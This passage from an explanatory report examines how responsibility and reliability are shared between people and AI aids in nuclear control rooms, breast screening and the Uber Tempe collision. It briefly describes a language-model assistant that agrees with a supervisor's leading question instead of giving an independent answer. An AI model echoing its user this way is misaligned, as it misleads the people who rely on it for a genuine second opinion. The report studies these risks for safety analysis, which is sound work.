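|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1. Produce an automatic diagnosis | Aid | Radiation alarm | Radiation, level and pressure for every generator | None | Naming a healthy generator |
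| 3.2. Make an independent diagnosis | Assisting reactor operator | Reactor trip | Water levels, with the aid's answer hidden | Later changes in level | Misreading a level |
| 3.3. Compare the answers | Shift supervisor | Operator reports a choice | Both answers and any failed inputs | Whether the answers agree | Treating agreement as proof |
| 3.4. Settle a disagreement | Shift supervisor and chemist | Answers differ, or one is missing | Water samples | Sample results | Accepting the aid's answer to save time |
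| 3.5. Confirm the generator to isolate | Shift supervisor | One answer remains | State of other cooling | Crew repeats the name | Approving isolation without enough cooling |

The old table listed one decision and one main error for identification. The new one lists five goals, four of them assigned to people, so the aid has added work as well as removing some.

The aid may not save time either. In the earlier estimate, a slow crew needed 21 minutes against a limit of 20, including three minutes to identify the generator. If the operator still waits until the crew has opened E-3 to start looking, and the comparison takes another minute, the total rises to 22. If the operator diagnoses independently while the crew works through E-0, only the comparison remains, and the total falls to 5 + 10 + 1 + 3 = 19 minutes. Most of this saving comes from moving the human diagnosis earlier, which the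 plant could do without buying the aid. The team would also have to check that the assisting operator has time to make the diagnosis then, and any disagreement would probably take the crew past the limit.

The crew still closes the valves. Where nuclear safety is at stake, ONR says a person should start or confirm any action an assistive system recommends. It advises against systems that act automatically unless someone objects in time. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this allows level 5 but not level 6, which is stricter than the consensus in the NRC staff's review of function allocation. ONR also says a failure of the system should not directly threaten safety or require a rapid response. The aid could meet both conditions if crews kept practising diagnosis without it.

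### How reliable the crew and the aid are together

Suppose, for illustration, that the aid names the wrong generator in 2 per cent of accidents and that the operator, working alone, would be wrong in 5 per cent. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of accidents. The THERP dependence equations give higher figures.

| Dependence | Chance that the operator is wrong when the aid is wrong | Chance that both are wrong |
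|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 18.6% | 0.37% |
| High | 52.5% | 1.05% |
| Complete | 100% | 2% |

A company that assumed independence would therefore claim a result about ten times better than high dependence justifies. Even hiding the aid's answer until the operator has chosen would not remove all the dependence, because some accidents are hard for both the operator and the aid. Thomas notes that a feedwater problem at the same time as a tube rupture can keep the generator's level almost steady. An operator watching for a rising level could miss the rupture, and so could an aid trained on accidents in which the level rose.

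The earlier figures for unusual accidents show how large this effect can be. Suppose the operator is wrong in 3 per cent of ordinary accidents and 43 per cent of unusual ones, which averages 5 per cent. The aid is wrong in 1 and 21 per cent. Even if neither influences the other:

- ordinary accidents: 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003
- unusual accidents: 0.05 × 0.21 × 0.43 = 0.0045
- total: 0.0048, or about 0.5 per cent

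This is nearly five times the figure expected if their errors were independent, although the operator has never seen the aid's answer. In unusual accidents, the operator and the aid are both wrong 9 per cent of the time. A safety case should therefore give separate figures for different kinds of accident.

THERP's equations also need care here, because Swain and Guttmann developed them for human tasks. If the analyst starts with the operator's error instead, high dependence gives 0.05 × (1 + 0.02) / 2 = 2.55 per cent. This is impossible, because the operator and the aid cannot both be wrong more often than the aid is wrong, which is 2 per cent of the time. The equations can serve as a rough guide, but their results are not measurements of people working with AI.

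The crew adds to these errors when it overrules correct answers. If it rejects 1 per cent of correct answers, the total error rate with high dependence rises to 1.05 + 0.98 = 2.03 per cent, slightly worse than the aid alone.

A plant could measure how much crews depend on an AI aid by making the aid give wrong answers in simulator sessions and counting how many crews accept them. It would need many crews for a precise estimate, because if seven out of 14 accepted a wrong answer, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 23 to 77 per cent.

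### Extending human reliability analysis to teams with AI

Existing methods can partly account for an AI aid. An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA could treat the aid as equipment that may fail, and its displays and accuracy as conditions affecting the crew. But the aid may also change how crew members divide their work and whom they believe, so analysts need performance shaping factors for the team as a whole.

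*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) offers candidates in four groups, including the AI's reliability and level of automation, people's experience with such systems, the balance of people and AI in the team, and the complexity of the task. It is a framework for studying collaboration, so it has no multipliers that an analyst could put into a formula like HEART's. Some of its ideas also need adapting for safety-critical work. For example, it suggests that a system could keep people from trusting it too much by adjusting its reliability to the team's performance. A plant should not deliberately make a diagnosis less reliable during an accident, but trainers could do so in a simulator.

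*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses several language-model agents to simulate a team for human reliability analysis. Analysts could use simulated teams to explore many versions of an accident that real crews have time to practise only once or twice. Before using the simulated error rates in a safety case, a company would need to show that the agents fail at the same tasks as real crews and for the same reasons. The Halden results would be a good test if the language models had not learned them in training.

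Regulatory guidance also has gaps. Dickerson and colleagues describe an assessment that found the NRC's guidance on adaptive automation adequate for reviewing how operators monitor a system and detect its failures, but inadequate for reviewing what triggers a change in automation and how that changes the operator's role. An AI aid that gives advice only some of the time raises the same issues.

### Language-model assistants for operators

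An assistant that uses a language model can answer an operator's questions in ordinary words. Its possible outputs are almost unlimited, so an analyst cannot list them all the way they could list every generator that a diagnostic aid might name. Designers can make the analysis manageable by restricting the assistant to a few functions, such as finding the relevant page of a procedure and displaying the original text.

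The wording of a question can also make the assistant's answer depend on the supervisor's own view. A supervisor who asks "Is it generator B?" may get agreement where a neutral question would have produced a different answer. The supervisor would then count the answer as a second opinion when it only repeated the first. Testers should ask the same question in neutral and leading forms and compare the answers.

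Researchers have tried language models on air traffic work. In 2024 Sinan Abdulhak and colleagues described CHATATC, an assistant built on more than 80,000 records of American programmes that delay flights on the ground. It could correctly state a past programme's length and cause, but had trouble identifying the largest or longest ones. In the same year Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun gave language-model agents control of simulated aircraft on conflicting courses. The best version resolved 119 of 120 conflicts, some involving four aircraft. With only 120 trials, the true failure rate could still be between 4 and 5 per cent.

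Both experiments tested the software alone, not a controller using it. Today's models are much stronger, but a better model would not settle the main question for a task analysis, which is how controllers perform with the software. A useful trial would have controllers handle the same traffic with and without the assistant, include some wrong answers from the assistant, and record how many the controllers caught and how long they took.

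### A reallocation that worked

Breast cancer screening in Sweden provides much better evidence about people working with AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score. Examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90 per cent went to a single radiologist (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*).

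The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

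| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The increase in detection became clear only with the full sample. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this increase was not quite statistically significant in an interim analysis of 80,033 women.

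The interval cancers are the best check on what the radiologists missed. There were 12 per cent fewer with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. This ruled out an increase of 20 per cent, which was the condition the researchers had set in advance for accepting the new arrangement. The trial therefore shows that halving the human readings did not greatly increase the number of missed cancers, but it does not show that the number fell.

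Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, did improve significantly, and with AI it was 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5 per cent. This measure can overstate the benefit of a system that finds harmless growths, because each one counts as a success. Some of the additional cancers were still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, and not all of those would have spread. However, about half of the increase in these early cancers was high-grade, and screening with AI also found 53 more invasive cancers.

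MASAI differs from the experiments in which people made an AI system's answers worse, because it mainly used the AI to decide which examinations were worth a second human reading, and at least one radiologist still read every examination. Radiologists also kept getting practice, doing more than 61,000 readings in the AI group alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, the AI acted as an independent third reader and the radiologists could not see its results. That design also improved on conventional reading and should produce less dependence on the AI, but it saves no human readings.

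Other hospitals could copy the arrangement easily. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, calls starting "a rather low bar" because it mostly means connecting the software to existing computer systems. But the trial tested version 1.7.0 of one product, Transpara. Before installing a later version, a hospital should run it on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known, and check whether any cancers that two readers caught would now go to a single reader. Screening services have many thousands of such images, but nuclear plants have records of very few real tube ruptures, so they would have to test each new version of a diagnostic aid almost entirely on simulated ruptures.

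## Adding AI components to responsibility models

If a diagnostic aid identifies the wrong steam generator, part of the cause may be a decision that a software developer made years earlier. A responsibility model that covers only the plant's staff would leave out that decision. A group at the University of York therefore extended the St Andrews notation to include the people who supply data for AI components and those who train, test and regulate the components. *What's my role?* (Ryan and colleagues) sets out the method, and *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2025) revises it.

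### Actors, occurrences and resources

The method starts from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", which Porter and colleagues analyse part by part. An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence such as a release of radioactive steam. Modellers mark an AI system's occurrences with an asterisk, so "name the damaged generator*" belongs to the AI aid, while the same phrase without the asterisk belongs to an operator.

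The modeller must also state which of the four senses of "responsible" applies. "The developer has the task of testing the aid with failed instruments" is specific enough for a model, but "the developer is responsible for the aid" is too vague.

Porter and colleagues divide role responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. They suggest checking that each role is clear, suits the context, is achievable with the support available, and does not conflict with the holder's other duties. A supervisor told to "check the aid's answer" has an unclear role, and cannot fulfil it if every reading in the control room comes through the aid.

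Resources, such as a training database or a warning on a screen, can connect people who never meet. A technician who calibrates a radiation monitor affects the readings that a developer later uses to train the aid, and so affects a crew that neither of them knows.

The lines between these elements mostly follow the St Andrews notation, but each "responsible for" line now has a label giving its sense, actors "use" resources, and any looser connection is an "association". The original York version kept "acts as", but the revision leaves it out. An actor may use a resource without needing it, so the diagram, unlike Simpson's formal version, does not show which missing resource would stop the work.

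### Building and analysing a model

Ryan and colleagues recommend that a team of specialists build the model together. For a medical tool, the team might include clinicians, machine-learning engineers, safety experts and lawyers. In the first phase, they produce an initial model of what everyone is supposed to do:

1. List the main people, institutions and AI systems involved in development and operation.
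2. List the occurrences and resources in operation, including legal duties and compliance with safety standards.
3. Work back from these to the development roles and resources behind them.
4. Label the relationships and draw the diagram.

In the second phase, the team considers how each part could fail. It uses ordinary HAZOPS guidewords for resources and seven guidewords for occurrences, which Ryan and colleagues drew up partly from the St Andrews work. The examples here are about the diagnostic aid.

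| Guideword | What the team looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | Work that falls short of the requirements | Developer tests the aid only with working instruments |
| Misassigned | Work that does not suit the actor who has it | An operator with no software training has to approve updates |
| Overloaded | Too many tasks, or tasks that are too demanding | Supervisor must compare diagnoses while briefing the authorities |
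| Duplicated or conflicting | Two or more actors doing the same or similar work | Aid and operator name different generators |
| Missing | Work that nobody does | Nobody tells the developer about a new type of instrument |
| Early, late or out of order | Work that happens at the wrong time | Aid changes its answer after the crew has started closing valves |
| Incorrect | Any other fault in the work | Aid names a healthy generator |

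Two of the failures that Baxter and Sommerville listed have no guideword of their own: a responsibility that its holder has not been told about, and one that depends on a single person. A team should probably check for both, since either could leave nobody to maintain the aid.

The team then works out how each failure would affect safety and records how it changes the type of responsibility. Suppose a radiation monitor fails during a tube rupture and the aid identifies a healthy generator as the ruptured one. The supervisor accepts the answer without comparing it with the assisting operator's.

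| Actor | Initial model | Analysed model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the task of testing the aid with failed instruments | Morally responsible for (insufficient) testing |
| Aid | Has the task of naming the damaged generator* | Causally responsible for (incorrect) naming of the generator* |
| Assisting operator | Has the task of making an independent diagnosis | No change, because the diagnosis was right |
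| Supervisor | Has the task of comparing the two answers | Morally responsible for (missing) comparison |

If an actor might also be legally liable, the team adds that to the model. One initial model can lead to several analysed ones, because wrong, late and missing answers could have different consequences. If the team does this work before the aid enters service, it can add a task or move one to a more suitable person, then analyse the model again.

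### Why an AI actor is only ever a cause

The York group holds that AI systems have no agency, so when the aid fails at its task, its role responsibility becomes causal responsibility only. An investigation therefore cannot stop at an occurrence with an asterisk. The team has to follow the lines back to the people and institutions that trained, tested, bought or approved the aid, and ask who should have prevented or caught the wrong answer. The team may find nobody at fault, because even a well-tested aid is sometimes wrong.

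For people and institutions, the original version used Porter and colleagues' two kinds of moral responsibility, attributability and accountability. Ryan and colleagues replaced both with answerability, an idea from the philosopher Angela Smith. People are answerable for something if others can reasonably ask them to justify it. Their reasons then determine whether they deserve blame, praise or neither.

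Ryan and colleagues made the change because they considered the older terms "overly condemnatory and restrictive" for safety work. Good safety practice encourages a "just culture", in which staff can report problems without fear of blame. Some risk also remains in any safety-critical system with AI components, so an accident can happen even when the developers took every reasonable precaution. In the tube rupture example, the developer is answerable for the missing tests. It might be a good justification that no simulator could reproduce the failure and that the developer had warned the plant, but a deadline probably would not be.

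Answerability is also easier to apply before an accident. The original version attributed an omission to a developer only if the developer could in practice have chosen otherwise, so a modeller had to guess whether pressure from managers would have removed that choice. With answerability, the modeller only needs to record that the developer would have to explain the omission.

The drawback is that answerability applies to almost anyone whose work falls short, so the label does little to distinguish a serious failure from an excusable one. The group has also not settled on one scheme, since Porter and colleagues kept attributability and accountability in the journal version of their framework, published in July 2025. A safety case that uses the method should state which terms it follows.

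### The diabetes tool

The York group tried the method on an AI tool that its members were developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. The tool predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within the next six months. It also shows which facts about the patient, such as body mass index, influenced the prediction most. A clinician uses it as a second opinion during a consultation and can disregard it. A wrong prediction could leave a patient untreated or lead to unnecessary treatment.

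The initial model included the clinic staff who had kept patient records over many years, the suppliers of software tools, the developer, two British health bodies, the clinician and the patient. It gave nobody the task of defining good practice for developing medical AI, because there was no established guidance. The revised model gives this task to the health regulator, though this is a stated assumption.

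Applying "insufficient" to the maintenance of the patient database led to the main finding. Among records that included the patient's level of deprivation, those of less deprived patients outnumbered those of more deprived patients by 20 to 1. About 5 per cent of the data was missing for the less deprived group and about 15 per cent for the more deprived group. Ryan and colleagues do not know exactly why, but suggest that clinics may test and report differently and that deprived patients may find it harder to get care. The tool could therefore be less accurate for more deprived patients.

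In the revised model, the developer has the new task of compensating for bias, because the developer has the skills to do it. One technique is imputation, which estimates missing values from the available data, but missing values are the smaller part of the problem. In a database of 21,000 patients with the same proportions, 20,000 would be less deprived and 1,000 more deprived. For a typical measurement, the developer would have about 19,000 values from the first group and 850 from the second, a ratio of 22 to 1. Filling every gap perfectly would only reduce the ratio to 20 to 1, so the developer would also have to find more records of deprived patients or give the existing ones more weight in training.

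The developer should report a separate error rate for each group of patients, because an overall rate would mostly reflect the less deprived patients. Similarly, a plant should report separate error rates for ordinary and unusual accidents.

No developer could remove the bias completely. If the developer reduces it as far as possible and discloses what remains, Ryan and colleagues would accept this as a justification for the tool's remaining weakness. The disclosure also gives the clinician grounds to question a prediction for a deprived patient.

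However, many of the remedies create work for the clinician. Ryan and colleagues published an extract from their original analysis that lists seven possible problems and a remedy for each. Two remedies are checks the developer can make on the quality of the software tools and the training data. The other five rely at least partly on the clinician, who may have to discuss the prediction with the patient, study the tool's explanation, follow the patient's progress or put clinical expertise first. Four of those five include using the explanation. The fifth addresses the possibility that the explanation adds little insight, which would weaken the other four.

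Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks could overload the clinician and lengthen consultations, and that the tool might increase the clinician's burden of risk. If the checks added two minutes to a ten-minute consultation, a clinician could see 15 patients in three hours instead of 18. A team will notice this problem only if it applies "overloaded" again after adding the remedies. It should then look for remedies that somebody else can carry out.

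### The problem of many hands

The gaps in the diabetes records are an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in 1980, called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for it. Some may escape blame they deserve, and others may take too much.

Staff at many clinics maintained the database over many years to care for patients, so nobody had the job of making the data suitable for training AI. The York group did not know who all these people were and drew them as a single actor, "Clinical Staff (1..N)". The symbol shows that many people are involved, but it does not help readers find out who did what.

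Finding out might not help much anyway. Ryan and colleagues compare the case to the philosopher Frank Hindriks's "problem of insignificant hands", in which many people together make a large difference although each makes almost none. In the 21,000-patient example, about 150 values of a typical measurement would be missing for the more deprived patients. If one nurse had recorded one more value, the missing share would have fallen from 15 per cent to 14.9 per cent.

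The new task avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on who caused the gaps. The developer can see all of them at once and act on them, despite not having created them. Ryan and colleagues would still ask clinic staff to explain their record-keeping if the answers might lead to better data.

The York method does not measure how much each actor contributed to an outcome. Porter and colleagues ask only whether an actor was a cause, though they note that philosophers have proposed several measures of causal weight. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published one in 2004:

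degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this actor's conduct decided the outcome. Suppose the tool makes a dangerous error only if at least 100 of the values are missing, and that 150 are missing. Fifty other values would have to be present before one nurse's omission decided the outcome, so the nurse's degree of responsibility is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The degrees for all 150 omissions add up to nearly 300 per cent, so they are not shares of a total.

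The formula matches the intuition that one missing entry matters very little. But the threshold of 100 is invented, and a developer could not easily find the real one. Ryan and colleagues say the model's inner workings are too obscure for anyone to establish an unequivocal causal link between faults in the training data and a poor prediction.

### Proposals to give AI systems responsibility

Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, propose "responsibility-aware" AI agents. These agents would estimate how responsible they would be for a possible harm and what sanction would follow, then lower the value they assign to risky actions accordingly.

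For example, suppose the software in a driverless car scores a fast route at 10 points and a slow one at 8. The fast route has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident, which carries a sanction of 500 points. If the software treats the car as fully responsible, the expected sanction is 0.01 × 500 = 5 points. The fast route then scores 5, so the car takes the slow one. If the software treats the car as one-fifth responsible, because other parties share the responsibility, the expected sanction is 1 point. The fast route then scores 9, so the car takes it.

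Dividing responsibility could therefore make each system less cautious, even though the danger to other road users is the same. Designers could avoid this by applying the full sanction to every system involved. Yazdanpanah and colleagues also see sharing tasks as useful, because a system copes better with failure if more than one agent can do each job.

The "sanction" in such a design is a number that engineers choose to set the car's goals, so nobody has to punish a machine. In both versions of the York method, Ryan and colleagues describe Yazdanpanah and colleagues as arguing that AI systems should be programmed to be responsible, and object that nobody knows a practical way to do it. The objection is reasonable, since Yazdanpanah's group offers a research agenda and not a working system. But the group also states that it is not suggesting anyone should treat an artefact as liable, so its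 position is closer to that of Ryan and colleagues than the York summary implies.

Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024) argue in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* that an AI system can share responsibility with the people who design and use it. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that responsibility is a role society assigns because doing so encourages good behaviour, so an actor does not need free will or consciousness to have it. They argue that sharing responsibility matters because AI systems can act too quickly for people to supervise every decision.

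A design by Basti and Giuseppe Vitiello has two safeguards. Developers first build ethical constraints into the training. For software that trades on financial markets, these might limit where the money comes from and where it goes. A separate program then checks each decision against written rules before the system acts. Unlike the trained component, this program can show its reasoning in full.

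A similar checker at the nuclear plant could block a recommendation to isolate a generator while the other cooling systems are inadequate, a hazard that the aid alone would miss. It could explain why it blocked the recommendation, but not how the aid arrived at it. People would also have to write the rules and make sure the checker received reliable readings from the cooling systems.

It is unclear how far Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues disagree with the York group. Mälardalen University's summary for the general public, *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?*, opens with the claim that AI systems must share "the burden of accountability", but later limits this to responsibility for tasks, not moral or legal responsibility. AI systems also have tasks in the York models, so on this reading the dispute is mostly about wording. But the paper itself also describes AI systems as possible "artificial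 moral agents" that inherit responsibility for outcomes, although it leaves ultimate responsibility with people.

Porter and colleagues consider it illegitimate to talk of transferring moral duties or moral responsibility to AI, and warn that people and companies could use such talk to avoid their own. For example, a plant's owner could say that the diagnostic aid "shared responsibility" for a release of radioactive steam, even though nobody could make the aid pay compensation.

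The York wording seems better for a safety case even if, as Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues might reply, the purpose of responsibility is to improve future behaviour, not to assign blame. Future behaviour will improve only if somebody retrains the aid, changes its rules or stops using it, so the safety case needs to name the person or institution that must do so.

### How well the method has been tested

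The York group has published two worked examples of its method. It modelled the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, when the accident report was already available, and the diabetes tool after identifying problems with the training data in earlier work. The examples therefore show that the method can represent known problems and suggest who should deal with them, but they are weaker evidence that it can find problems nobody has noticed.

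Porter and colleagues have since applied a version of the notation to an invented collision at sea. A remote operator loses the connection to a crewless ship, which switches to autonomous control. Because of salt on its cameras, the ship doesn't recognise another vessel in time, and the collision kills several of that vessel's crew. Porter and colleagues do not hold the operator morally responsible for failing to steer the ship, since this was impossible without a connection. They then consider what else the operator could have done, and add a possible failure to warn the other vessel to their analysis. An analyst who had considered only the operator's official task of steering might have missed this.

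When they published the revision, Ryan and colleagues reported positive feedback from experts but had not run a formal study with safety practitioners or used the method on a real safety case. They also had no firm criteria for deciding whether an actor is answerable for a failure or only a cause of it, so different teams could label the same failure differently. Researchers could test this with little effort by giving several teams the same initial model and failure and comparing their labels.

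Engineers may also hesitate to write down that a colleague would be answerable for a failure, because lawyers can use a safety case after an accident. Ryan and colleagues argue that the record can protect people by showing that they took reasonable care. That is probably true where the model led to a remedy, but a record of a known problem that nobody fixed could show a lack of care.

The method is for AI components with a specific purpose, and Ryan and colleagues leave general models such as ChatGPT for later research. A plant that gave its operators a language-model assistant would depend on a supplier that might change the model without knowing how the plant used it. The initial responsibility model would need at least one extra task, finding out about such changes before they reach the control room, and a named person to do it.

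## The Tempe collision and the question of unfair blame

Ryan and colleagues also applied their notation to a real collision. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the Volvo with an experimental automated driving system. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. A court later convicted the driver, but prosecutors never charged the company.

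### The last six seconds

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the sequence of events, using the car's data and video of the driver. The car was travelling at about 44 mph. Most of its classifications came from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
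|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, expected to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, expected to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
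| 2.6 | Bicycle, expected to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane. Plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path. Steering round it is no longer possible, so the system recognises an emergency and holds back its braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
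| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph | |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from what that type of object usually does. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the past positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. A new object had no known speed, so the system usually predicted that it would stay still. If the classification lasted a little longer, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It therefore tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would keep crossing. Uber also had not designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

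Uber defined an emergency as any situation needing braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the driver could take over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. If, after that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

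The one-second delay probably mattered less than the late recognition. The system could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if it had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. In Uber's own simulation, revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided her. This result is encouraging, but Uber was testing the software on a collision it had already studied.

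### The safety driver's task

An analyst could describe the driver's work in the same form as the earlier task tables.

| Row | Entry for the safety driver |
|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent any collision that the system will not prevent |
| Cue | The hazard itself, and the car's failure to react to it |
| Information needed | The road ahead, and what the car is about to do |
| Decision | Will the car deal with this, or must I? |
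| Action | Brake or steer, with hands already hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake |
| Feedback | The car slows or turns |
| Time | About 2 to 4 seconds at Tempe |
| Possible errors | Looking away, or waiting too long for the car to act |

The decision row describes a choice that was hard to time. Uber expected drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not for every misclassification. But the system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, so a driver who waited to see whether the car would brake could have used up most of the time available.

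The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. Its estimate of 2 to 4 seconds to react looks low, because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, and a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would at constant speed. From 44 mph, hard braking would have stopped the car in about 70 feet. Herzberg entered the driver's normal field of view when the car came out of a curve 243 feet away from her, so the driver could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

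It is unclear whether anyone could have stayed attentive enough. The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and people can effectively watch a display where little happens for only half an hour. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber recommended a break every two and a half hours but required one only after four and a half hours of continuous driving. An analyst should have expected lapses of attention and designed the test so that a lapse would not kill anyone.

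However, the driver's inattention went well beyond an ordinary lapse. Few people can watch an uneventful road perfectly for hours, but her distraction was easily avoidable. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the collision, but its data showed no interaction then.

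The driver could still respond to a clear request to take control. About 19 minutes before the collision, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Uber had provided an early alert for expected handovers, such as leaving the mapped route, but not for the start of an emergency.

### Responsibility before and after

Ryan and colleagues drew one model of what everyone was supposed to do and another of what happened. The table simplifies both models. The later entry for the regulator is based on the NTSB's criticism.

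| Actor | Before the collision | After the collision |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | Oversees the testing of automated vehicles | Answerable for (insufficient) oversight |
| Uber's test division | Has a moral duty to ensure a just safety culture, and the tasks of assessing risk, developing the system, and training and monitoring drivers | Answerable for (insufficient) risk assessment and (insufficient) monitoring of drivers |
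| Automated system | Has the task of warning of a collision* | Causally responsible for the (late) warning* |
| Safety driver | Has the tasks of watching for collisions and intervening | Answerable for (insufficient) monitoring and (late) intervention, and criminally liable for endangerment |
| Other road users, including Herzberg | Follow the rules of the road and watch for collisions | Herzberg causally responsible for crossing in front of the car |

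The model is useful mainly for tracing how other people's shortfalls added to the driver's burden. Uber had several other ways to prevent a collision, and it had removed or neglected most of them.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the collision, which suggests it could have solved them before. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The real benefit might have been smaller, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top of the range for detecting pedestrians.

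Uber had also removed a second person from the car. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver because a new tablet made recording easier, and this let the company run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to the driver using a phone. Other developers, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

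Supervisors could have spotted the phone use, because every car had a camera facing the driver. They rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's. The test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled safety, but had no experience in safety management.

NHTSA invited companies to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing a car with a person inside. In effect, both regulators left it to Uber to decide whether one driver was enough.

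The models represent Uber's test division as a single actor, so they cannot show who decided to remove the second operator. Ryan and colleagues recognise this as the problem of many hands. They also mention pressure to deliver and staff who felt unable to raise safety concerns, so an individual engineer might have had a reasonable explanation for their actions even if the company did not.

Ryan and colleagues would have held Herzberg answerable if she had survived. She crossed illegally at night, and the NTSB thought methamphetamine might have impaired her judgement. But the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, even though signs prohibited crossing there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after her death. A fuller model could include the city as the actor responsible for the road layout, although the NTSB did not name the bricks as a cause.

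### The legal outcomes

In 2019, prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity, because a trial could have tested how civil law applies to a safety-critical system with AI components.

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

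The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of evidence in civil claims for damages. But a reader who sees the driver named as the cause and the company as a contributor could easily mistake the finding for a judgment of blame.

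### Gaps, crumple zones and sinks

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and influence its behaviour. If a machine learns, its maker may be unable to predict what it will do, and its user may be unable to control it. Blaming either would then be unfair, which leaves a responsibility gap. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility did not cover them.

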